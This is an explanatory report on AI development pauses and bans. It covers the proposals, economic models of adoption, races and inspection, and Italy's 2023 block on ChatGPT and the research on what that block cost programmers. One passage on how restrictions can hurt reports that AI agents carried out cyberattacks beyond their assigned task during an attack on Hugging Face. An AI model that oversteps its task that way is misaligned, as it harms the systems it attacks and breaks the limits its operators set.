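# How pauses and bans on AI development affect safety and the adoption of safer alternatives

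## What a restriction can do to a safer technology

Governments, campaigners and AI companies have proposed pauses and bans on AI development for safety reasons, and have carried out a few. A pause temporarily stops the development, training or release of a technology, either until a set date or until developers or officials meet a condition. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. Most of the current debate is about frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached.

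The Standard reports that in September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and to permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields. Two months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that progress should slow down, but that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable".

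Supporters of both proposals appeal to safety, but they disagree, partly about how large the danger is and partly about how a halt would affect the safer alternative. A halt gives developers and regulators time, but somebody still has to build the safer system in that time, and the halt may remove some of the means of building it.

### What a restriction stops, and how it ends

A restriction can fall on research, on the training of new models, on their release, on their use, or on an input that developers need. The choice matters for safety work because a ban on research also stops the search for remedies, unless it includes an exemption, while a ban on release still lets developers study a finished model for faults in the laboratory. Italy restricted use when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and the developer could go on training models elsewhere. Export controls on chips restrict an input, and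 Amodei supports them although he opposes a pause. The congressional bill would restrict training, modification, fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) and the release of models not yet on the market.

Restrictions on use can also apply inside a company. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's legislative proposal includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model for recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI models build better AI models, which then do the same.

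A policy called a pause can either stop safety research or expand it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes both kinds. In the first, a company stops both capability and safety research and uses all its computing power to serve customers. In the second, it stops only capability research and moves the freed computing power to safety research. To enforce the first, a regulator has to check that no chips are used to train or improve models. To enforce the second, the regulator also has to judge whether work labeled as safety research really is, and some research plausibly serves both purposes.

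How a pause ends matters as much as how it starts. A pause with a fixed date expires whether or not anyone has learned anything. The bill's pause would end when the new department had its staff and rules, which could happen before anyone had built a safer model or long after. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, so the check on each model would come later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that restraint should not be pictured as a single pause followed by an unaltered race. He prefers restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with a standard that developers can meet before they go on to the next. He also thinks governments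 are less likely to adopt a restriction that has no plan for lifting it.

### Rules about designs and rules about results

Many restrictions allow a technology on certain terms rather than banning it. A design mandate requires a specific technical design, while a performance standard sets the result a product must reach and leaves the design open.

Car headlamps show the difference between requiring a design and requiring a result. Jalopnik's *Why Headlights Went From Warm And Yellow To Retina-Searing White* reports that US law required two round 7-inch sealed-beam lamps from 1940, with the bulb, reflector and lens in a single unit, and allowed four smaller ones instead from 1957. Anyone with a good lamp of another shape had to wait for officials to rewrite the rule. The Federal Register (2007) records that manufacturers later developed rectangular sealed beams and lamps with replaceable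 bulbs, and that the standard was changed to allow them. A rule based on results would have set a minimum for the light reaching the road and a maximum for the light reaching other drivers' eyes, and allowed any lamp that met both.

The mandate still allowed some improvement. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, explained in a letter that a halogen bulb was legal inside an otherwise legal headlamp, so manufacturers could keep improving the parts that the rule did not cover. Even under a performance standard, a safer technology may still be illegal. The agency amended its rules again in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) to permit adaptive headlamps, which reshape their beam to give more light without dazzling other drivers. Jalopnik notes that the US rules require these lamps to react faster than the European and Canadian rules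 do, so a lamp that meets the European requirements may still fail in the United States.

Choosing the right kind of rule for a dangerous technology is harder than the headlamp example suggests. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop of US officials and researchers, several of whom thought performance standards better in the vast majority of situations. The participants also acknowledged that few studies had tested this claim. Performance standards work best where an inspector can measure the result, as with smoke from a chimney. Nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the regulator has to rely on predictions. Participants suggested that design standards might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. Frontier AI seems to meet only the first of these conditions, because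 the risk may be high but there is no proven safe design to prescribe. Participants also discussed a compromise called an equivalency clause, under which the rule names a design but lets a firm use another if the firm can show that it performs as well.

### What counts as a safer alternative

A safer alternative is either a safer version of the restricted technology or a different technology that does the same job with less harm. For AI, the term covers at least three outcomes, and people who agree that a pause should "lead to safer AI" may have different ones in mind.

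The most modest alternative is a safer version of the same model. Its developer might improve its alignment, so that it pursues the goals the developer intends, or its security, so that thieves cannot copy it and criminals cannot easily misuse it. A pause on release suits this work, but a pause that also forbids modification and fine-tuning could hinder it, because much of the work consists of further training.

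The safer technology could also be a different kind of system. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal to give up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead, meaning narrower or less independent systems that would still deliver many of the benefits. Carlsmith guesses that this would sacrifice more than Aguirre hopes. A restriction's effect on such tools also depends heavily on how the law defines the systems it covers. The congressional bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and such a threshold would seem to include a very large narrow tool but not a small general agent.

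Finally, the alternative may be the existing practice. If a government bans an AI system that reads medical scans, doctors keep reading them, and if it bans driverless cars, people keep driving. Nobody has to invent this alternative, so it is easy to overlook when judging a ban. It may well be safer than the AI system, or it may be worse, and the only way to find out is to compare the harm each does.

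### How a restriction can help

The benefit advocates usually name first is time for safety work. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believed that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Carlsmith argues that time matters even if AI systems come to do most of the alignment research.

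Gan observes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. A short delay achieves a lot if the research is productive, but the same protection could take years if it is weak. Carlsmith suspects that the easier gains come early. With ideal coordination, he would expect a delay of at least a few years to be worthwhile, but he is much less sure about decades.

A restriction can also give developers a reason to look for safety fixes they would otherwise have put off. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning invention prompted by a rule or price that makes the old technology more expensive or illegal. For example, if a company may not sell a model until it passes a safety test, the company loses revenue every month the model does not pass, and a method of passing becomes valuable to whoever finds one. This incentive depends on the company being allowed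 to sell the model once it is fixed. A ban without exceptions gives makers of the banned product no reason to fix it, although it may reward makers of a substitute.

A restriction can also protect careful companies from less careful competitors. Safety testing takes time and money, and a company that does it properly may lose customers to one that does not. Amodei accepts that commercial rivalry can produce this kind of "race to the bottom", and his preferred remedy is reputation. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, so it is weak evidence without outside support. A legal restriction works more directly by removing the poorly tested product from sale. The careful company then no longer has to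 match that product's price or release date, provided that the rule covers every serious competitor.

### How a restriction can hurt

People can learn about some of a technology's harms and remedies only by building or using it, and a restriction can prevent that learning. The summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is an example. OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, and Amodei gives the attack as one reason his position hardened. Because the warning came from agents in operation, the episode is an argument against stopping all work with models. It is a weaker argument against delaying the next generation, since researchers could keep studying the current one. How much learning a pause would prevent therefore depends on whether the faults of future models are already visible in current ones, and researchers can only guess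 whether they are.

Leakage is the movement of restricted activity to people, places or methods the rule does not cover. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic even about regulating companies within one country, where a government can hold them all to the same standard. He is more pessimistic about restraint between countries, because some may refuse to join, others may cheat in secret, and a limit on research into algorithms would be hard to verify. The harm from leakage is closely tied to the lead, meaning how many months one developer or country is ahead of the next. A developer with a lead can slow down alone to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until the next developer catches up. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch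 up if the frontier stopped moving.

A pause may also create an overhang, a buildup of computing power and ideas that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Gan cites figures showing that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that trend continued through a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards could use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe or legitimate to build, but according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also warns that a moratorium could let computing power accumulate, leave many developers just below the threshold and ready to race, or provoke a backlash. Supporters of a pause can answer that the rule could also cover chips, or that officials could lift it in steps. Both measures would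 require more control over the industry than a simple halt does, and Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power over AI.

The last harm is the continued use of something more dangerous. A pause on new models leaves the old ones running, and in Gan's model, an AI system is a source of danger every month it stays in use. If the next version would have been safer, people keep using the more dangerous one during the delay. The same reasoning applies to older practices that AI might replace. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, list new cures for diseases among the benefits that slower progress could postpone, although they also want the United States to prepare for possible pacing. Existing models might reduce this loss. One of Reed's interviewees argues that society is still far from fully adopting them, so people could keep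 finding new uses for them during a pause at the frontier.

### Six questions for every case

None of these effects is certain, and several can occur together. Which one dominates depends on the circumstances of the restriction, which six questions help identify.

1. Was a safer substitute within reach? A restriction can push a nearly finished substitute into use. If none is close, users return to the older practice, go without, or look for a way round the rule.

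2. Did the rule bind rivals? This includes foreign rivals, and also small developers or new methods that fell outside the legal definition.

3. Was safety work exempt? An exemption on paper may be worth little if researchers lose access to the models or the computing power they need.

4. Did learning need use? Some faults appear in a laboratory, and others only when large numbers of people rely on the product. The answer affects which stage a pause can stop without also stopping the discovery of remedies.

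5. Did the rule name a design or a result? A named design can shut out a better one that arrives later, while a required result is of little use if nobody can measure it.

6. What ended it? A restriction may end because developers met a safety condition, because a date arrived, or because governments and companies lost patience. Only in the first of these cases does the ending itself give any evidence that the technology had become safer.

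## When waiting makes a technology safer, and when rivals undo the gain

Economists have built mathematical models of two of these questions: whether people have to use a technology to learn its dangers, and whether rivals keep advancing while a careful developer waits. Most of the numbers in the models are guesses, so the models can't establish whether a pause is a good idea. But readers can use them to see which guess a recommendation depends on and how wrong that guess would have to be to change the recommendation.

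### One decision-maker and an unknown danger

The simplest case has no rivals. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman imagined a planner for a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and may switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also cause a disaster, in which its abilities turn out to do serious harm in many sectors. The sectors using it then suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

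Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes one less likely. The planner compares what a sector would gain this year by switching with what it might lose for good. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)].

N and O are the current productivity of the new and old technologies, so the left side is this year's gain. On the right, μ is the planner's current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket adds up the later losses, which are the old technology's output that the sector could have returned to, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output (δ is the damage per unit of N). The planner discounts the future at the rate ρ, and g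 and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

At first N is barely larger than O and the fear of disaster is greatest, so almost no sector passes the test. As N pulls ahead and μ falls, the sectors with the least to lose begin to switch. Acemoglu and Lensman tried the model with a 20% initial chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assumed that any disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. With the new technology growing at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the formula, most of the switching comes late, with roughly 3% of sectors having switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

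A faster-growing technology can warrant slower adoption. In the same example, raising the growth rate to 3.8% stretches full adoption to almost 60 years. The faster technology spreads slightly sooner at first, because its advantage grows more quickly, but after 40 years it has reached only about 30% of sectors. One reason is that the possible damage also grows faster. The other is that most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of the total, while an irreversible disaster could destroy nearly all of it. In the formula, the last term becomes very large as G approaches ρ.

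This argument supports slow use, and only indirectly a pause in development. The new technology in the model improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, whereas AI companies need customers, or investors who expect customers, to pay for their research. The result about growth also holds only if the damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits. If it doesn't, faster growth may justify faster adoption.

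Private firms in the model switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order if the sectors most dangerous to the public are the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore considered a rule that pauses use of the technology in high-damage sectors until a set date and lets the other sectors choose freely. They proved that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation whenever firms bear less than the full damage.

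### Learning that needs users

The planner in that model learns simply by waiting, however many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption mainly for simplicity and noted that early adoption might teach people something. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made the opposite assumption and often reached the opposite advice. (Joshua Gans, at the University of Toronto, is a different economist from Li Gan, whose pacing model the previous section introduced.)

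Gans's model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted it. If no one adopts it, the planner faces the same uncertainty in the second period.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and would do damage of 3 if the technology is harmful. The chance of harm is 45%, and the planner gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. Full use in the first period then brings an expected loss of 0.35. The planner also learns from it whether the technology is safe, and the 55% chance of a safe second period is worth 0.495. This is more than the expected loss, so the planner should go ahead.

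That answer depends on being able to withdraw the technology. If adoption were permanent, the same planner should not start at all. At a 30% chance of harm, a planner who can reverse course should allow every use at once, while one who cannot should begin with about 60% of them. So whether Gans's conclusion or Acemoglu and Lensman's applies to a particular harm depends on whether researchers can find it in a laboratory and whether people can stop using the technology afterwards. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it cannot take back a model whose files it has published for anyone to download.

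*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) applies the same idea to two competing designs. Suppose each has a 40% chance of being harmful. If the whole economy uses the first design and nothing goes wrong, the probability that it is harmful falls to zero in the model, while the second design's stays at 40%. If each design serves half the economy without incident, both probabilities fall to 25%. A rule that blocks one design therefore also stops people from learning about it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a ban will steer developers to a safer alternative, because the alternative's own harms stay unknown until people use it.

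Gans then compared what a regulator might do after one design has proved harmful. A ban on further research always did worse than a ban on use. Both bans sent researchers to the other design, but the research ban left the harmful version in use at a stage when it did more harm than good. A tax equal to the harm did at least as well as a ban on use, because it still allowed the use of an improved version if the benefits outweighed the harm. In many cases, making firms pay for damage after it occurred did better than the tax.

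These rankings apply better to ordinary harms than to catastrophes. In Gans's main model, each improvement adds to a design's benefits while its harm stays the same size, so enough research can make a harmful design worth having. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to ability, so improvement never makes the harmful technology worth having. Liability also works only if there is a court and a defendant who can pay. Both would still exist after the AI harms Gans mainly considers, such as misinformation and lost jobs, but they might not after an irreversible loss of control over AI.

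### What a month of waiting is worth

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled that loss of control in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period from when an AI system can automate software engineering to when one can outperform top human experts at virtually everything. It measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from running the current AI system and the rest comes from training a stronger one, so a pause removes only the hazard from training.

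The hazard still ahead at date t, A(t), is the sum of the monthly hazards from t to the end of the period. An extra month of safety research removes a share m of it, so the gain from waiting is about m × A(t). During that month, the current model adds some danger, w(t). Waiting is worthwhile if m × A(t) is greater than w(t). Waiting has a similar drawback in RAND's model of driverless cars, because the danger from human driving continues until safer cars arrive.

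Waiting a month can lower or raise the total hazard, depending on which model is in use. As an invented example, suppose the remaining hazard is 0.30, which corresponds to a 26% chance of catastrophe, and a month of research removes 5% of it, or 0.015. If the current model adds 0.005 during that month, waiting lowers the total by 0.010. A more capable model might add 0.020, in which case waiting would raise the total by 0.005. Research would then have to remove more than about 6.7% of the remaining hazard each month to justify the delay.

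Doubling the length of a pause less than doubles its benefit, because each month's research starts from a hazard that earlier research has already reduced. With the first set of numbers, waiting 12 months brings about nine times the benefit of one month at the initial rate. It lowers the hazard from 0.30 to 0.21 and the chance of catastrophe from 26% to 19%.

In Gan's own scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, and an extra month of pause helps less as development advances. At the start, it reduces the hazard by 0.117. By month 15.9 it has no benefit, and after that a pause at the usual rate of safety research increases the hazard, because the current model is dangerous to keep running and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. This is a problem for proposals that wait for an alarming sign before stopping. Pausing later can make sense if stronger models help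 researchers learn faster and knowledge gained from weak models goes out of date. When Gan tripled the research yield over the period and let half the early knowledge fade, the best time to start a 12-month pause moved from the first day to month 9.2, but the later start improved the result by only about three percentage points.

All this assumes that the developer resumes where it stopped, at the pace it would have followed without the wait. In practice it would have more computing power after the wait. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that waits a year can carry out its original research programme with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest can go to safety research or to customers.

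Gan uses this to design a policy in which the lab spends a year entirely on safety research, then develops new models at the old pace and puts all its spare computing power into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Customers get no service until month 30, but over five years they lose only 13% of its value. A less cautious version, which relies on safety research being as productive as assumed, reduces that loss to 4.1% but leaves a risk of 8% instead of 2%.

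The 18-month period and the 75% risk are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give much lower median estimates of the risk, between 5% and 10%. The figure for the productivity of safety research also rests on judgement, because it comes from fitting the model to the project's estimate that strict safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40%. The rule comparing m × A(t) with w(t) holds in the model whatever numbers are used.

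If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm because the lab would spend longer running dangerous models. Gan calculated that, in that case, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power to create a year's delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### Rivals who skip the precautions

The lab in Gan's model has no competitor, so a 12-month limit on delay stands in for one. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models competition between developers who choose either a SAFE or an UNSAFE strategy. A SAFE developer spends resources on precautions and advances one step per round. An UNSAFE developer skips them and advances faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. The first developer to finish takes a large prize, and two who finish together share it. Developers copy the strategies that seem to earn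 more.

How much precautions slow developers down determines when unsafe play spreads even though developers would earn more if all of them were safe. If the prize is so large that little else matters, and UNSAFE developers move one and a half times as fast as SAFE ones, two UNSAFE developers finish in two thirds of the time. Together they earn more per round than two SAFE developers unless the chance of disaster is above a third. But an UNSAFE developer also wins the race against any SAFE one it meets, so unsafe play spreads by copying when the chance of disaster is below about 78%.

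When the risk is between a third and 78%, developers tend to adopt a strategy that leaves them all worse off, and a rule requiring everyone to play SAFE would help. Below a third, the same rule lowers welfare. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, Han and colleagues (2021) found that sanctions which slow down unsafe developers can become over-regulation where the risk is low, because everyone loses the benefit of speed. Rewards for safe developers did not have this drawback.

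The lower threshold should worry regulators, who would have to know the probability of a disaster before deciding whether to punish unsafe developers. It also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also hurts bystanders, developing safely becomes better for society at a probability below a third, which strengthens the case for punishment.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to the earlier model, starting six months behind the leading country. The rival does its own research and also absorbs ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less left to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its place. In this scenario, a one-year pause spent partly on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%.

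Other kinds of restraint do much worse once the rival is racing. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk, for example, slows development only when that risk gets too high. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's models alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide chance, which includes the rival's models, from 80% to 97%. This is because the ceiling delays the leader late in the process, when its models are already highly capable, and the rival catches up with models that are equally dangerous and less well protected. Making the leader do its research with older models also raises the worldwide risk, to 87%. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period, with 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers it to 41%.

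### Why a kept agreement becomes harder to enforce

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. If both countries pause for 24 months and continue their safety research, the chance falls to 7%.

That last figure depends on what happens after the first country finishes developing its AI. Gan's main calculation assumes that this country's success ends the danger from both, perhaps because it uses its AI to defend against the other's. If each country instead continues until its own AI is finished, the chance of catastrophe after the same two-year pause is 79%. The model does not determine which assumption is right, and the choice between them changes the chance of catastrophe far more than whether one country pauses alone or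 both pause together.

Even a pause that both countries obey becomes less secure over time. Their models and the gap between them stay the same, but both countries keep adding computers. A government that starts cheating in the second year can put much more computing power into a secret programme than it could have at the start, so it can close the same gap faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated from the first day, 8.61 months if it began after a year, and 5.74 months if it began after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

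Gan then asked how long two governments would keep paying for inspections. More frequent checks can make up for the shorter time to respond, but they cost more, and eventually the cost exceeds what one of the governments gains from the agreement. With the baseline numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means the governments would never sign it. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors can confirm this, it lasts 25.5 months, because the pause is safer and both sides have more reason to preserve it.

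These dates look precise, but they rest on inputs of very different kinds.

| Figure in the scenario | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe from the leader's models at full speed | 75% | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| Follower's distance behind the leader | 6 months | Assumed, within the project's range of 4 to 8 |
| Follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause | 12 months | The project's estimate, to which Gan fitted the model |
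| Catch-up time after 12 and 24 months of a mutual pause | 8.61 and 5.74 months | Calculated |
| Risk if both race, if the leader pauses for a year, if both do | 80%, 29%, 27% | Calculated, assuming the first to finish ends the danger |
| Each government's gains and inspection costs | Various | Chosen for illustration |
| Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping | 18.9 | Calculated from the chosen gains and costs |

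Researchers can at least test the six-month figure against the measured gap between US and Chinese models. How the follower keeps up matters a great deal. A follower that relied on its own research and had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. Two such countries could not reach an agreement at the baseline inspection cost.

"Enforce" is also too strong a word for what the model shows. With just enough inspection to make cheating not worth the risk, inspectors catch a cheat in time in only about 32% of cases. A government that cheated anyway, through recklessness or because it valued victory more than Gan assumes, would succeed about two-thirds of the time. But success may gain it little. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule after 36 months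 and still finishes first. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

### What builds up while everyone waits

The growth in computing power that shortens an agreement is also the basis of the overhang argument. The argument became prominent in 2023, after an open letter called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter, which Gans quotes, did not ask anyone to stop making chips, and it said that AI development in general could continue. Critics replied that computing power would keep building up during the pause, making a sudden jump possible afterwards.

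The argument holds only if four things are true. Companies must keep buying chips that they aren't allowed to use for their largest training runs, and researchers must keep finding better methods. Developers must be able to use these chips and methods to build more capable models soon after the pause ends. And a sudden gain in capability must be more dangerous than the same gain spread over a longer time, for instance because testers have less time between models.

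Whether a pause reduces risk in Gan's single-lab model depends on the last assumption, that each step in capability carries the same danger whether the lab takes it quickly or slowly. Under this assumption, a burst of progress after a pause reduces the total risk because the lab spends less time running each of the more dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing during it. Waiting adds 0.028 to the hazard, and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster progress removes.

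Few people who worry about an overhang would accept that assumption, and Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. Nobody has measured how danger and speed are related. Much of the scenario is based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which itself warns that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends.

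Extending the pause to hardware would help against cheating as well as the overhang, because a secret programme launched in the second year would have no more computing power than one launched in the first. When Gan let computing power double every three months instead of six, the agreement lasted only 10.9 months, so slower growth should make it last longer. But a hardware freeze would also take away the extra computers that let a lab return to its old pace after a pause and still have most of its capacity free for safety research. And if safety research achieves nothing, a pause without growth in computing power only adds to the risk, because the lab cannot make up the time afterwards.

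Officials could instead lift the pause in steps. One way is Gan's policy of a year of safety research followed by development at the old pace. In the scenario, the lab would return to four times as much computing power and could use only one eighth of it for capability research. In the model, the lab obeys this limit, but an actual regulator would have to enforce it for another 18 months, while the lab had the means to go faster and perhaps a rival close behind.

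Both of Gan's models also assume that the rules don't affect the growth of computing power. A company barred from training larger models has less reason to buy chips, though it may still want them to serve its customers. If purchases fell during a pause, the overhang would be smaller than the past rate of doubling suggests, and an agreement between rivals would last longer.

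## Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

Gans's argument for early adoption holds only if people can withdraw a technology after a fault appears. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, took a similar step in spring 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The authority acted over privacy concerns rather than fears of catastrophe, and Italians lost access to the chatbot for four weeks.

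The case began with a leak on 20 March, which involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). On 30 March the president of Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. He used a power in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, that lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023) gives two grounds besides the leak: OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models.

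The order was about data, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI itself therefore blocked access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records, and told the authority it was willing to cooperate.

### Nine conditions

OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine conditions. Seven were due by 30 April, and the authority promised to suspend the block as soon as OpenAI met them. The company had to:

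- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
- show users a privacy notice before they signed up or came back
- let non-users as well as users object to the use of data about them that it had obtained from others
- correct false statements about people or, where that was technically impossible, delete their data
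- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest" instead
- let users object to such training if it chose legitimate interest
- ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age, and turn away minors.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for verifying users' ages, which it had to start carrying out by 30 September.

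OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had published the training notice and a form for objecting to training. It also offered to delete false information about people because, it said, it could not yet correct what a model had learned. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's permission. The authority had asked for tools for people connecting "at least" from Italy, but OpenAI offered the objection form throughout Europe, and anyone could read the notice on its website. The age check for returning users applied only in Italy.

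OpenAI could readily offer a safer version of the service because most of the work consisted of notices, forms and account settings. Correcting false statements was the only condition that might have required new research, and the authority accepted deletion instead. The block is therefore weak evidence that bans induce innovation, since it made OpenAI adopt known remedies sooner than it otherwise might have but didn't lead anyone to invent new ones.

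### The fine and the court

The authority continued its investigation after the service returned, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, the authority accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 leak, training its models before identifying a legal basis, giving users an inadequate privacy notice and lacking a system to verify their ages. It also alleged that OpenAI had never run the media campaign, and it ordered a new one lasting six months.

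OpenAI met the seven conditions for restoring ChatGPT in Italy to the authority's satisfaction within 17 days, but the campaign, which was due after service resumed, was still in dispute three years later. This is only one company and one regulator, but it suggests that the block gave the authority most of its bargaining power. A regulator that wants a slow or expensive remedy may have to make it a condition of lifting the restriction, which would also make the restriction last longer.

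AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate". The Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI supply a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it a year later on grounds of jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the European Union deals mainly with the privacy authority of that country. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Italian authority opened formal proceedings. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that it should have handed the whole unfinished case to Ireland.

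PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The charges therefore remain unproven, but the judgment doesn't clear OpenAI of them. OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the new campaign, so the April 2023 conditions were not at issue.

### What the block cost programmers

Researchers used the sudden loss of access to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. Their data came from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, which records the time of every public change. In three papers, they compared the change in Italian developers' activity when the block began with the change over the same days in countries without a block, and attributed the difference to the block. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if activity in the two groups would have changed by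 the same amount without the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky finished the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the block was still in force. A year later they replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more people and reached a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then followed developers for four months.

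| Paper | GitHub users | Compared with Italy | Period | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and two after | Whether a user published a release, meaning a finished version of a program |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | Whether a user did any productive work that day, and how much of it project owners accepted |
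| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Number of projects started, code changes saved and changes proposed each week |

Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper is the source of the claim that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The 50% figure refers only to the chance of publishing a release, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere between roughly a tenth and nine-tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant fall in their three broader measures of activity, and none at all among users without an affiliation.

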